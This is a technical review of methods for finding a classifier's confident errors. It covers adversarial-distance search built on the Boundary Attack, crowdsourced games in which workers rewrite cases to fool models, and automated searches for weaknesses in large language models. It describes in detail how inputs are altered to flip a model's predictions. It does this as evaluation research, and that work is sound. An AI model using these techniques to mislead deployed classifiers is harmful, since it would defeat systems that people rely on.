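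If an image needs unusually little alteration to change its classification, given its confidence score, that score may therefore come from a fragile pattern. In one of the photographs, the classifier seemed to call a dog a cat because of a pale hand. After a tiny alteration it called the animal a dog, and a tool that highlights the most influential parts of an image marked the dark nose. The evidence for "dog" was already in the picture, so a small change was enough to correct the error.

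This explains why errors might be more common among images whose label changes after a small alteration, but such a change does not prove that the original label was wrong. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) describes how a slight change to the pixels can make a network call a tiger cat a bus, even though it classifies the original image correctly. Experiments are needed to determine whether errors are more common among images whose labels are easy to change.

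### What the attack costs

Bennette and colleagues altered the images with Brendel, Rauber and Bethge's Boundary Attack, which needs only the classifier's labels. The attack starts from an image of random noise that the classifier puts in a different class from the original. Each step moves this image sideways, at the same distance from the original, and then slightly towards the original. The attack keeps the new image only if the classifier still puts it in a different class. The image therefore moves along the boundary between the classes and gets closer to the original until the steps become too small to make progress.

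The attack adjusts the size of its sideways steps so that about half of them stay on the right side of the boundary. If far fewer do, the steps are too large for the local shape of the boundary, and the attack shortens them.

This search takes many predictions. Brendel and colleagues report that their attack used about 1.2 million per image on ResNet-50, a standard image network, averaged over 20 images. At that rate, a pool of 2,000 images would need 2.4 billion. If a web service charged a tenth of a cent per prediction, the search would cost $2.4 million before anyone labelled an image. Bennette and colleagues call their method query-efficient, but they count queries to the oracle and don't report how many times they ran the classifier. They may have needed fewer predictions per image, since their networks were smaller than ResNet-50 and a rough ranking may not require running the attack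 to the end. Even so, the method is far more practical for someone with a copy of the classifier than for someone who pays for each prediction, though both treat it as a black box.

### Results on images

Bennette and colleagues tested the search on three image datasets with deliberately different sources of error. The three classifiers each had eight convolutional and three linear layers, and the researchers calibrated them with temperature scaling.

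| Images | Critical class | Source of the errors | Accuracy on validation data | Accuracy on test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 cats and dogs | cat | No black cats in the training data | 81% | 81% |
| 202,599 faces (CelebA) | male | Trained in colour, tested in greyscale | 98% | 81% |
| 50,025 items of footwear (UT-Zap50K) | not shoe | Overfitting: 75 passes through the training data, where 25 were enough | 98% | 94% |

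They removed the boots from the footwear data to make the task harder, and used only 10,000 of the test faces to limit computation. For each dataset, they drew 1,000 random pools of 2,000 images that the classifier had assigned to the critical class with confidence above 0.65, and allowed each search 50 labels.

The adversarial-distance search had the highest average standardised discovery ratio on all three datasets. The bandit, the coverage search, lowest-confidence sampling and random sampling had ratios near 1 on the animals and the footwear. Their ratios reached almost 2 on the faces because the switch to greyscale had left the classifier badly overconfident.

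On the animal images, the classifier was close to calibrated for those it called cats. Yet after 20 labels the adversarial-distance search had found four times as many errors as the confidence scores predicted, and after 50 labels more than twice as many. Most of the early errors were dogs with pale fur or pale backgrounds, which is consistent with a training set whose cats were all light-coloured. Calibration is an average over all the images called cats, so it hid this group of errors, as it hid the white dogs in the earlier example.

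The ratio's fall from four to about two suggests that the useful signal runs out quickly. If all 50 labelled images had similar scores and the final ratio was 2.2, the last 30 labels must have had a ratio of about 1, which means they revealed only about as many errors as the scores predict. The search's advantage would then have come from the first 20 images it chose from a pool of 2,000. Bennette and colleagues saw the decline on the other datasets too, and suggested using adversarial distance to find the first few errors for a search that learns from the labels it receives.

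Lowest-confidence sampling and the coverage search found more errors than the adversarial-distance search because they labelled cases with lower confidence scores. Random sampling is the fairest comparison because it labelled cases with about the same range of scores as the adversarial-distance search. It found fewer errors than that search did, so an image's adversarial distance contained information about errors that its score did not.

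Bennette and colleagues also compared how widely the searches spread out, and found hardly any difference. They took this as evidence against Bansal and Weld's worry that the searches would get stuck in pockets of errors. But their formula measures the average distance from each pool image to the nearest labelled image, whether or not the classifier got the labelled image wrong. A bandit could spread its 50 questions across the whole pool and still find most of its errors in one place. Bansal and Weld were concerned about the variety of the errors, which the formula does not measure.

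### Beyond images

The Boundary Attack was designed for images and runs the classifier a very large number of times. Bennette, Dufek and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors*, replaced it with an attack that works on any numerical features. They generated 50,000 artificial cases spread evenly over the range of each feature, recorded the classifier's confidence for each, and trained a small neural network to reproduce those scores. Because they could inspect this network, they could compute which way to move a case to change its score. They moved each case in small steps until the original classifier changed its prediction. The rest of the search was unchanged.

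The method needs 50,000 predictions plus one for each step of each case, a tiny fraction of what the Boundary Attack would need. However, the pseudocode for the steps has a gap. It moves a case in the direction that most increases the difference between the imitation's current output and its output for the original case. The two outputs are identical at the start, so no direction increases the difference to first order. The printed rule therefore gives no movement, and the working program must do something else.

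The researchers tested the method on support vector machines with biased training data from three numerical datasets: the subjectivity sentences reduced to ten features, nasal and oral speech sounds, and two types of yeast protein. Each search received 50 labels for a pool of 250 cases, and the researchers averaged the results over 100 random pools. This was the first direct comparison between adversarial distance and the facility-locations search.

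- **Subjectivity sentences:** the classifier had little or no overconfidence. The adversarial-distance search had a ratio of about 1, and all the other searches were below 1.
- **Speech sounds:** the adversarial-distance search quickly reached a ratio of about 2 and stayed there. The facility-locations search got there later, and the others stayed at about 1 or slightly above.
- **Yeast:** every search had a ratio above 1, because the classifier was very overconfident at high scores. The adversarial-distance search was well ahead at first, then its ratio declined.

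The facility-locations search did well once it had an error to learn from, but often needed many labels to find one. Bennette and colleagues again suggest starting it with the errors that adversarial distance finds, but they did not test the combination.

The photograph classifier and the sentence subjectivity classifier were both nearly calibrated, but adversarial distance uncovered a group of confident errors only in the photograph classifier. In the sentence classifier, it found no more errors than the confidence scores implied. A ratio of 1 could mean that the sentence classifier had no such group, or that it had one whose members were not unusually easy to alter. The experiment can't show which explanation is correct.

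The yeast figures are weaker evidence than 100 repetitions might suggest, because the test set has only 490 cases. Every pool of 250 contains more than half of them, so the pools overlap heavily. None of the three comparisons includes most-uncertain sampling, the baseline that beat the coverage search in the disputed re-run.

Bennette and colleagues expect the imitation network to become less accurate as the number of features grows, which would affect most text and image classifiers. They also left out datasets with categorical features, such as a person's occupation, because it isn't clear what counts as a small change to a category. Reviewers asked how well the search would work on a classifier trained to resist adversarial attacks, but the researchers did not have time to test this. Such training is meant to remove the fragile patterns that the search looks for, so it could make easily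 altered images rarer without reducing the classifier's confident errors.

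## People rewriting cases against the model's rules

The searches described so far choose cases from a fixed pool, so they can't find errors that the pool doesn't contain. For example, a film-review classifier that treats the word "best" as strong evidence of praise will probably misread "The best thing about this film is that it ends." If no review in the pool uses "best" this way, labeling the entire pool wouldn't reveal the fault. A person who knew how much weight the classifier gives to "best" could write such a sentence in seconds.

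*Contradict the Machine* (Vandenhof and Law, 2019) combines this kind of writing with a bandit. Workers label cases from the pool, as in the earlier searches, but they can also rewrite a case that the classifier got right into one that it gets wrong. Vandenhof's longer paper, *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models*, describes the same design.

### Paying people to find errors

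Beat the Machine, the game in which web workers tried to submit pages that a classifier would get wrong, had already let people look for errors outside a pool of pages. Attenberg and colleagues compared it with a standard check that divides the range of confidence scores into equal bands and samples the same number of pages from each. The adult-content classifier got 16% of the sampled pages wrong, compared with more than 25% of the players' submissions. For the hate-speech classifier, the figures were 9% and 27%. In a quarter of the errors that players found, the classifier had been 100% confident that the page was harmless.

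These percentages overstate the game's advantage if submitting a page takes more work than labeling one. A reviewer labels the next page shown, while a player has to find a page on the web and can see the classifier's prediction before deciding whether to submit it.

The researchers also had to redesign the game several times. In an early version, players mostly sent harmless pages that the classifier had flagged as offensive, because these were easy to find. Some sent random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. The researchers then set a separate task for each kind of error. Players still learned only the classifier's decision on each page, not which features led to it.

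### Rules that imitate the classifier

Contradict the Machine gives workers a simplified account of the classifier's confident predictions, in the form of short rules. One example is

best = 1 and bad = 0 ⇒ positive

which covers every review that contains "best" and doesn't contain "bad".

To learn the rules, Vandenhof and Law mark each case 1 if the classifier assigns it to the critical class with confidence above τ, and 0 otherwise, which needs no human labels. They then adapt CART (Classification and Regression Trees), a standard algorithm for growing decision trees. CART tries splitting the cases in two on each feature, keeps the split that best separates the 1s from the 0s, and then splits each group the same way.

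Suppose 40 of 100 reviews are marked 1. CART usually measures how mixed a group is by its Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of 1s. The impurity of all 100 reviews is 0.48. If 30 reviews contain "best" and 24 of them are marked 1, the groups with and without "best" have impurities of 0.32 and 0.35, and the weighted average is 0.34. CART would split on "best" if no other word gave a lower average.

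Each path through the finished tree becomes a rule, and a case can follow only one path, so the rules never overlap. A limit on the number of conditions keeps the rules short enough for workers to read.

DSP chooses its patterns to group similar cases, whereas these rules separate the classifier's confident predictions from everything else. The rules therefore describe the classifier's behavior more closely. However, they may leave some pool cases uncovered, and workers never see those cases. The rules are also approximate, and a rule's *precision* is the share of the cases it covers that the classifier assigns to the critical class with high confidence.

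### What the worker can do

The worker receives a rule and a random pool case that it covers, and takes one of three actions:

- *Identify:* the true label is not the critical class, so the case is already an unknown unknown, and the worker returns it.
- *Modify:* the classifier was right, so the worker edits the case until its true label changes, while making sure that the rule still covers it.
- *Reject:* the classifier was right, and the worker can't think of such an edit.

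Suppose the case is "The best film I have seen this year." A worker could rewrite it as "The best thing about this film is that it ends," which is negative but still fits the rule. If the classifier calls the new review positive with confidence above τ, the worker has created an unknown unknown. Changing "best" to "worst" also makes the review negative, but it breaks the rule and would probably change the classifier's prediction too.

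*Challenge AI Mind* (2018) describes a system in which workers made the opposite kind of edit, trying to change the classifier's answer. After each attempt, a technique called LIME estimated how much each word had contributed to the prediction, and the interface coloured the words accordingly. In one scenario, a worker replaces "excellent" with "effective", and the sentiment classifier's answer changes to neutral. It is debatable whether that answer is an error, since the new sentence is less enthusiastic. Contradict the Machine avoids some of this ambiguity by requiring the true label to change.

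As with UUB, the reward for a question is 1 if it produces an unknown unknown, minus a cost. Here the error counts whether the worker found it or wrote it, and each of the three actions has its own fixed cost.

For a given rule, let p be the probability that a case is already an error, r the share of the other cases that workers reject, and q the probability that an edited case is a confident error. Vandenhof and Law describe these quantities in words, and together they give an expected utility of

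p × (1 − cost of identifying) + (1 − p) × [(1 − r) × (q − cost of modifying) − r × cost of rejecting]

Suppose the costs are 0.1 for identifying, 0.3 for modifying and 0.2 for rejecting, with p = 0.05, r = 0.1 and q = 0.6. The expected utility of a question is about 0.28, compared with −0.05 if the worker could only label cases at a cost of 0.1 each. The worker can edit a correctly classified case, which would be a wasted question in UUB.

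### Thompson sampling over the rules

Each rule is an arm of the bandit. The searcher doesn't know p or q for any rule, so the algorithm keeps a Beta distribution for each of them, along with the frequency of rejections.

A Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), spreads probability over the numbers between 0 and 1 and has a mean of a/(a + b). Beta(1, 1) is uniform, so every error rate is equally plausible. Each error adds 1 to a, and each correct prediction adds 1 to b. Suppose a rule starts from Beta(1, 1), and 3 of the 10 cases drawn from it are errors. If the rule's error rate is p, the probability of a particular sequence of 3 errors and 7 correct predictions is p³(1 − p)⁷. Multiplying the uniform distribution by this and rescaling gives Beta(4, 8). Its mean is 4/12, or 0.33, slightly above the observed rate of 0.30 because the uniform start counts as two imaginary draws, one of them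 an error. The standard deviation is 0.13, so the true rate is still quite uncertain.

The distribution for q changes only when a worker edits a case. If workers rejected one of the 7 correctly classified cases and edited the other 6, and 5 of the edits produced confident errors, the distribution for q would be Beta(6, 2), with a mean of 0.75.

*Thompson sampling*, which William Thompson published in 1933, uses these distributions to decide where to look next:

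1. For every rule, draw a random value of p and a random value of q from their current distributions.
2. Compute each rule's expected utility as if these values were the true ones.
3. Choose the rule with the highest result, show a worker a random case that it covers, and update the distributions with the outcome.

Under Thompson sampling, a rule with few draws has wide distributions, so it sometimes gets a high random value and the search tries it again. UCB does this by adding an explicit bonus, whereas Thompson sampling needs no exploration constant. Considering only p, suppose one rule has Beta(4, 8) and another has Beta(1, 3) after two draws with no errors. The less-tested rule gets the higher random value about 33% of the time. After 20 draws with no errors, it would have Beta(1, 21) and get the higher value less than 1% of the time.

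The starting distribution matters when errors are rare. Beta(1, 1) gives an untested rule an expected error rate of 0.5. If about one pool case in ten is an error, Beta(1, 9) is a more sensible start. With Beta(1, 9), 3 errors in 10 draws would give a mean of 0.20 instead of 0.33.

### The Mechanical Turk study

Vandenhof and Law tested the method with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The classifier was a logistic regression on single words.

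| Dataset | Cases | Classes | Gain in utility over UUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pang2005 | 10,000 film reviews | positive, negative | 67.5% |
| McAuley2013 | 500,000 food reviews from Amazon | high (4–5 stars), low (1–2 stars) | 32.1% |
| Almeida2011 | 5,000 text messages | spam, not spam | 68.5% |

To make sure there were enough unknown unknowns, the researchers biased the training data in two ways. They clustered the data and deleted one cluster, much as in the earlier experiments with planted errors. They also balanced the classes, using the same number of training examples from each. If one message in ten is spam in real use, a classifier trained on data that are half spam will tend to label too many messages as spam.

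The gains are in utility, so they aren't percentage increases in the number of errors found. If every question reduced utility by 0.2, a search that found 40 errors with 100 questions would have a utility of 20. A search with 67.5% more utility would have found 53.5 errors with the same number of questions, which is only 34% more.

### Where the gain came from

Vandenhof and Law also ran two reduced versions of their method, one of which chose rules at random instead of using the bandit. Its utility was not much different from that of the full method, so the bandit contributed little in this study.

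The option to edit may be part of the reason, because choosing the right rule matters less when workers can turn correct predictions into errors. Suppose 30% of the cases under one rule are already errors, and 5% of the cases under another. If workers could only label, at a cost of 0.1, the expected utilities would be 0.20 and −0.05, a gap of 0.25. With editing and the same other numbers, they are about 0.45 and 0.28, a gap of only 0.16. The study may also have been too short for the bandit to learn much about each rule.

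The other reduced version gave workers no rule to satisfy but kept the rest of the method. Its utility was much lower on the food reviews and the text messages, so the rules helped there. Without a rule, a worker who wants to make a review negative will often just swap "best" for "worst", which a word-based classifier handles well. The rule forces the worker to keep the words the classifier relies on and change the meaning some other way.

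On Pang2005, the rules made no such difference. Vandenhof and Law attribute this to the rules' low precision (60.7%). About four in ten of the cases the rules covered were not confident predictions of the critical class, so an edit could satisfy a rule without producing a confident error.

Yet the gain over UUB on Pang2005 was 67.5%, almost the largest of the three. Neither the bandit nor the rules can explain much of it, so the workers' freedom to edit cases is the most likely cause. Workers created a substantial share of the errors, in addition to those they identified in the pool. The study didn't include a version of UUB whose workers could also edit cases, which would have tested this directly.

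An error from the pool is a case that somebody really produced, whereas a written error shows only that a failure is possible. A worker who discovers that "the best thing about this film is that it ends" fools the classifier can also reuse the joke with small changes and earn the full reward each time. Bansal and Weld found the same near-duplicate problem in UUB.

The method also assumes that workers know the true labels and report them honestly, whereas Attenberg and colleagues had trusted judges check the players' submissions. A classifier that uses only which words occur is easy to fool by rearranging them, but workers might find it much harder to write cases that fool a classifier that takes context into account.

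### Images, and language models as writers

In *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, Han, Dong and Demartini (2021) object to both Beat the Machine and Contradict the Machine because most people can rewrite a review but few can produce a convincing photograph on request. In their method, people describe images instead of making them. The method measures how similar each photograph is to the others in two ways, by the classifier's features and by the nouns in the descriptions. A classifier trained without aeroplanes might place one among the birds, while the descriptions group it with other aeroplanes. The method adds the photographs with the greatest mismatch between the two measures to the training data, with correct labels, then retrains the classifier and repeats the process.

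A serious drawback of the method is the labour of describing all 1,000 test images. Han and colleagues used ready-made captions, five for each image. Each image contained one of six kinds of object, and naming the object takes less time than writing a caption, so anyone paying for captions could instead have every test image labelled for less money and find all the errors.

For text, a language model may be able to write the new examples instead of people. In *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024) showed a classifier's confident errors to people and to GPT-3.5, a language model far weaker than today's best. Each person or model proposed a reason for an error, then a different reason why the classifier might fail on similar texts, and wrote labelled examples to match each reason. Retraining on GPT-3.5's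 examples reduced the number of confident errors by 22.37%, compared with 15.78% for the human examples. GPT-3.5's examples also cost less than a tenth as much, though people did better on some tasks that were more familiar to them.

Accuracy stayed about the same after retraining, so the total number of errors can't have changed much. Some of the reduction in confident errors probably came from errors whose confidence fell below the threshold, which helps only if somebody checks the low-confidence cases. The experiment also measured how well the new examples repaired a classifier, not how many errors a writer could find on a fixed budget. So it is still unclear whether a language model could replace the workers in Contradict the Machine.

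## Groups of errors in large language models

A large language model, a program trained to continue text, doesn't fit the search problem neatly. It answers in words instead of choosing from a fixed set of labels, so there is no critical class. Somebody has to write the questions before there is a pool, and the answers often come without a confidence score. But the budget is still limited, and one error may help find others. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 choose their next question by looking at past errors. Most of them use other language models to write the questions and check the answers, so the budget goes to computing instead of human labels.

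### Searching Wikipedia near past errors

Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, search the English Wikipedia (7.1 million pages, 28.8 million paragraphs) for facts that a model gets wrong. Their method, stochastic error ascent (SEA), uses the paragraphs most similar to past errors as its regions, so the regions change from round to round instead of being fixed beforehand.

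1. SEA draws 40 paragraphs, spread evenly over 13 Wikipedia categories.
2. GPT-4o, a language model, writes multiple-choice questions about each paragraph and rewords them, giving 25 per paragraph. The model under test answers from memory.
3. If the model gets more than half of a paragraph's questions wrong, the paragraph becomes a *source error*, and SEA removes it from the pool.
4. For each source error, SEA finds the 50 most similar paragraphs. It compares embeddings, first with the summaries of whole pages and then with paragraphs inside the closest pages.
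5. It picks 40 of these paragraphs at random, tests them, and returns to step 3.

Twenty rounds use 20,000 questions to test 800 paragraphs, about 0.003% of the pool. When GPT-4o was the model under test, writing the questions cost about $33 and answering them about $8.

SEA also tries to discard source errors that don't lead to further errors. It links each source error to similar ones from the next round, averages the error rates of everything it can reach through these links, and discards the source error if the average is below 0.5. As printed, this rule would never discard a linked source error, because the links lead only to other source errors, which all have error rates above 0.5. But Song and colleagues report that the rule improved the search, so their program presumably also counted paragraphs that the model handled well.

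After the first round, SEA has no equivalent of UUB's exploration bonus. The opening batch has 40 paragraphs across 13 categories, or about three per category. If the model fails on a fifth of the paragraphs in some category, three draws will find none of these failures about half the time, and the search can then reach that category only by moving there through similar paragraphs. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the opening batch.

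SEA therefore favors errors similar to those it has already found. When the researchers ran it on six models, starting from random paragraphs regardless of category, the errors clustered in ten topics, six of them about sport. They interpreted this as a systematic weakness. It could also reflect Wikipedia's many near-identical pages on teams and seasons, since a search by similarity moves easily between them. Finding many errors there does not show that the models do worse on sport than on subjects the search never reached.

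### What SEA beat

The most useful comparison replaced every guided batch with random paragraphs and kept the same question writer and scoring rule. On four models, the error rate over all the questions asked so far barely rose with random selection, while with SEA it rose steeply and then levelled off. SEA without pruning fell in between. Song and colleagues plot these results without a table of values, but the curves are direct evidence that similarity to past errors helped to find new ones.

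SEA found 40.7 times as many errors as Automated Capability Discovery, in which a language model invents tasks from its own knowledge. This ratio is hard to interpret because it counts failed tasks for one method and source errors for the other.

The other baseline, AutoBencher, also writes questions from Wikipedia pages. With 2,000 questions per model, the average error rate was 0.38 for SEA and 0.30 for AutoBencher. If SEA used its usual batches of 1,000 questions, it ran only a random first batch and one guided batch. Much of the gap could then come from how each method picks its first pages and writes its questions.

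### Faulty questions look like errors

In SEA, the oracle is a language model given a Wikipedia paragraph. Five students checked 1,000 randomly chosen questions against their source paragraphs and found that every answer was present and correct.

In another experiment, Song and colleagues gave GPT-4o 1,000 questions it had answered wrongly, this time with the relevant text, and it got only 28.6% right. They conclude that GPT-4o mostly relies on its memory, even when the text contradicts that memory. But the low score also raises doubts about the questions, some of which may have been ambiguous, with a second defensible option. The students checked the answers against the paragraphs, which would not necessarily reveal such ambiguity.

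Any search for failures collects faulty questions, because a model "fails" them more often than sound ones. If 2% of questions are faulty and the model misses all of those and 20% of the rest, faulty questions make up about 9% of its errors. Checking a random sample of the errors would be more informative than checking a random sample of the questions.

### A bandit with thousands of topics

Xu, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale*, return to the bandit, with topics as the arms. They want difficult test material for models that already score nearly full marks on the standard tests. For translation, a language model divided five broad subjects into ever narrower ones, ending with about 3,200 topics. One query to a topic works like this:

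- A language model with web search finds a passage of 20 to 40 words on the topic.
- Three systems translate the passage from English into Czech, Chinese, German and Ukrainian.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro, another language model, grades the translations from 0 to 100. The passage's difficulty is 100 minus the average grade.

The goal is to name the ten topics with the highest average difficulty, which is a *best arm identification* problem. It differs from minimising regret, as UUB tries to do, because only the final choice of topics counts, not the errors found during the search.

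UUB and UCB both start by drawing once from every region, which here would take 3,200 queries. Xu and colleagues instead use a form of ε-greedy that tries a topic it has never sampled with probability 0.7, and otherwise samples the topic with the highest average so far. A cap on draws per topic stops it from getting stuck on one.

At that setting, trying every topic once takes about 4,600 queries. Xu and colleagues report that the search has caught up with the best possible choice at roughly that point. (Their main text puts the remaining gap below 0.1 after 4,500 queries, but their appendix implies a gap of 0.6 after 6,000.) So the search saves queries by sampling most topics once and only the promising ones many times, not by skipping topics.

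The appendix compares the difficulty that each search's own draws suggested with the difficulty Xu and colleagues measured separately. These are the averages for the top ten topics after 6,000 queries:

| Search | Difficulty according to its own draws | Measured difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 23.98 | 23.98 |
| Greedy, no cap | 22.66 | 22.65 |
| Greedy, limited to 10% of topics | 18.26 | 18.26 |
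| Random | 35.81 | 16.62 |
| Best possible choice | – | 24.56 |

Random search chose badly because it ranked topics on one or two draws each. With thousands of topics, some will produce a terrible translation on their only draw and rise to the top of the list by chance. Greedy search also starts with one draw from every topic, but it then keeps sampling the ones that look worst, which exposes the flukes. It closed most of the gap between random search and the best choice, so most of the gain comes from retesting. Balancing exploration and exploitation adds a little more.

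The agreement in the ε-greedy row is perfect, probably because each topic had at most 25 passages. Once a search has drawn all of a topic's passages, its average equals the measured value. New passages on those topics might be somewhat easier.

Xu and colleagues estimate that ε-greedy costs a hundredth as much as random search, since it reaches a higher difficulty for $104 than random search does for $10,403. The figures for the larger budgets come from simulated topics.

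They repeated the experiment with factual questions on 5,160 subjects, each with 25 subtopics, and ε-greedy again clearly beat random search. They also tried a bandit that estimated a topic's difficulty partly from topics with similar keywords. It did no better than ε-greedy, which they take as a sign that the difficulty of neighbouring topics is only weakly related. However, shared keywords are a crude measure of similarity, and SEA did gain from embeddings of whole paragraphs.

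The objective does not reward variety. The five hardest translation topics were all legal: "Prison vs. Jail", "Leasehold Estates", "Future Interests: Reversions", "Removal Jurisdiction" and "Victim Impact Statements". These results suggest that the translator struggles with English legal terms, but they reveal little about its other weaknesses.

The choice of grader also matters. When Xu and colleagues guided the search with MetricX, a separate program that scores translations, difficulty measured by MetricX rose from 17.3 to 20.1 between 2,000 and 20,000 queries, while difficulty measured by Gemini's grades fell from 6.5 to 5.7. The search had apparently found passages whose translations MetricX scores badly but Gemini grades well. Guiding the search with Gemini's grades, or with an average of the two, raised difficulty on both measures.

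Smaller budgets leave less evidence about each cluster. *FailureScope* (2026) divides its test tasks into 25 clusters and treats three tests per cluster as the minimum for a usable failure rate, which requires 75 tests in total. With a budget of 25, equal shares give each cluster only one test, so *FailureScope* recommends allocating tests in proportion to cluster size. Even then, at most eight clusters can receive three tests. With about 100 tests or more, equal shares do slightly better because the small clusters get enough tests.

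### New groups or more of the same

*ProbeLLM* explicitly chooses during its search between looking for new groups of errors and finding more errors in a known group. It starts from questions in existing benchmarks and grows two trees of new ones. In the *macro* tree, a language model is asked to write a question on a subject unlike those covered so far. In the *micro* tree, it makes small changes to an earlier question, such as swapping one name for another, to see whether the failure recurs. The model writing the questions can search the web and run code to find the right answer, and GPT-5.2 judges the tested model's reply.

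A UCB rule guides the search within each tree:

failure rate of questions grown from this one + β × √(ln(visits to its parent) / visits to it)

This is UCB with an adjustable constant, β, on the exploration bonus. The choice between the macro and micro trees also depends on past results.

The stated goal is to maximize a utility that sums min(failures in the group, m) over all groups found. With a cap of m = 3, two groups with 8 failures and 1 failure are worth 3 + 1 = 4, and three groups with 3 failures each are worth 9. This is a compromise between the fixed reward in UUB and Bansal and Weld's coverage reward, which falls off steeply after the first error in a neighbourhood.

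But the search rule counts failures instead of using this utility, so a failure of a new kind adds as much to the failure rate as the tenth failure of an old kind. Variety comes only from the instruction to the macro writer. If the micro tree yields more failures, the rule tends to favour it, even after its groups have reached the cap.

The search still found more groups than the benchmarks did. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the failures on existing benchmarks formed 4 clusters averaging 60 failures each, while the failures from the search formed 19 clusters averaging 13. Both sets contain about 240 clustered failures, so the search didn't produce more groups by finding more errors.

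On the same model, 71% to 90% of the generated questions produced errors, depending on the starting benchmark, compared with 38% to 67% for an earlier automated method called AutoDetect. These rates depend on both the question writer and the search, since a writer can raise them by asking harder questions about everything. The main comparisons don't include a version that picks at random which question to build on, so they can't separate the two effects.

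### Finding the edge of a known group

After finding a few related errors, a searcher needs to work out how far the group extends. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) opens with an example in which GPT-5 wrongly answered that Montreal is further north than London and that a traveller from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go south. Both mistakes would make sense if the model associates cold places with the north. A person could confirm that the two errors belong together, and a program could then propose further candidates.

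In their formal version, the true label of every case is already known, so finding errors costs nothing. The budget pays a person to say whether a case belongs to a particular group, or slice. The output is a second, small classifier that decides membership for all the remaining cases. The search goes as follows:

1. Represent every case by the internal activations of a language model, Llama 3.1 8B.
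2. Train the small classifier on the few cases whose membership is known.
3. Ask the person about the case on which this classifier is least confident.
4. Add the answer, retrain, and repeat until the budget runs out.

This is most-uncertain sampling in its original role of training a classifier, here one that has to learn the boundary of the group.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on online comments from a dataset for detecting toxic language, using annotations already in the data as the groups. Some groups concerned identity, such as comments about women or Christians, and others concerned reactions, such as "disagree" and "sad". The classifier could recognise the identity groups accurately with a few hundred labels. Its accuracy on some of the reaction groups barely improved with fewer than 1,000 labels, probably because no particular words mark a comment that people disagree with.

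On the "disagree" group, three rules based on uncertainty beat both random sampling and three rules that spread the labels over varied cases. The best results came from four combinations of input and classifier. Two of these use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

| Input | Classifier | Best test accuracy | Labels used |
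|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's activations | Neural network | 85.8% | 250 |
| Llama's activations | Support vector machine | 81.0% | 3,500 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Neural network | 82.2% | 1,460 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Support vector machine | 83.0% | 1,000 |

The claim that 2% of the labels are enough comes from the first row, which used 250 of about 12,500 available labels. But each row gives the highest accuracy on the test data during the run. Someone searching without test labels would not know to stop at 250, and the highest point on a jagged curve is partly luck. Zhang and colleagues also don't report what share of the comments belong to the group. If 80% don't, a program that always answers "no" would be right 80% of the time, which would make the four results much less impressive.

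A larger limitation is that the groups are kinds of comment, and Zhang and colleagues don't report whether the language model misjudges the toxicity of any of them more often than usual. The results show that a few labels can outline some groups that people have already named. Finding a group of errors that nobody has named would be harder, and the method has no step that looks for one.

### None of these searches measures confidence

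The systems in this section count errors regardless of the language model's confidence, so none of them searches for unknown unknowns in the sense of errors made with confidence above a threshold τ. SEA and *ProbeLLM* score answers as right or wrong, and Xu and colleagues average grades. The confidence scores used by Zhang and colleagues come from the small classifier and concern group membership, not the language model's answers.

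This matters most for SEA because its questions are multiple-choice, and the model has to pick an option even when it can only guess. With four options, a random guess is wrong 75% of the time, and a paragraph whose content the model hasn't learned would almost always become a source error. If the model could have indicated uncertainty, many of these errors might have been known unknowns.

Song and colleagues asked GPT-4o five of the questions in open-ended form. When asked what year James B. Stump received his doctorate, it answered 1998 without hedging, but the correct year was 2000. When asked which event included a series by the photographer Mimi Cherono Ng'ok, it named the wrong exhibition and added a paragraph on why her work suited it. These answers sound confident, but five examples are too few to show how common such errors are.

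A searcher could add a threshold by counting only errors where the model assigns its chosen option a probability above τ, if the provider reveals that probability. Okutomi (2026), in *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, works in this direction by ranking subject areas by how much a model's confidence varies and how many overconfident mistakes it makes on two-option factual questions. The ranking helped to predict where a model would benefit from criticising its own answers and being allowed to abstain, but simpler rankings based directly on the labels predicted this better.

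Okutomi also measured how far small disturbances shift a model's internal activations. The shifts were not clearly larger for confident errors than for confident correct answers, although they should be if confident errors rest on fragile reasoning. Adversarial distance may therefore be hard to adapt to language models, because that search relies on errors being unusually easy to disturb. Rewording a question and checking whether the answer changes might miss the same errors, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

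## When guided search beats random sampling

A guided search uses some of its labels to find out where the errors are. It beats random sampling only if this information improves how it uses the remaining labels, which depends mostly on how the errors are spread over the regions.

### A worked example

Suppose a pool has 1,000 cases in 20 regions of 50, and 50 cases are errors. Two regions hold 20 errors each, and ten others hold one each. All the confidence scores are about the same, so most-uncertain sampling can't usefully rank the cases. The budget is 60 labels.

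Random sampling finds 60 × 0.05 = 3 errors on average. A searcher who knew which two regions were rich in errors, but not which cases in them were errors, would use all 60 labels there and find 60 × 0.4 = 24 on average. No search that draws at random within these regions can expect to do better.

A searcher who knows nothing at the start might use this rule:

1. Label one random case in each region, which takes 20 labels.
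2. Split the other 40 labels equally among the regions that showed an error.
3. If no region showed one, spend the 40 labels at random over the whole pool.

The first step finds one error on average, as 20 random labels would, but it can also help locate a rich region. Each rich region yields an error with probability 0.4, so the first step finds an error in at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. That region then has 19 errors among its 49 remaining cases, and labeling 40 of those cases finds 40 × 19/49, or about 15.5, errors on average. If a region has only one error, the first step finds it with probability 1/50, and any further labels there are wasted.

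| Regions that show an error in step 1 | Probability | Errors found with 60 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Both rich regions and no others | 0.13 | 17.5 |
| One rich region and no others | 0.39 | 16.5 |
| At least one rich region and at least one other | 0.12 | 10.5 |
| Only regions that are not rich | 0.07 | 1.1 |
| None | 0.29 | 2.0 |

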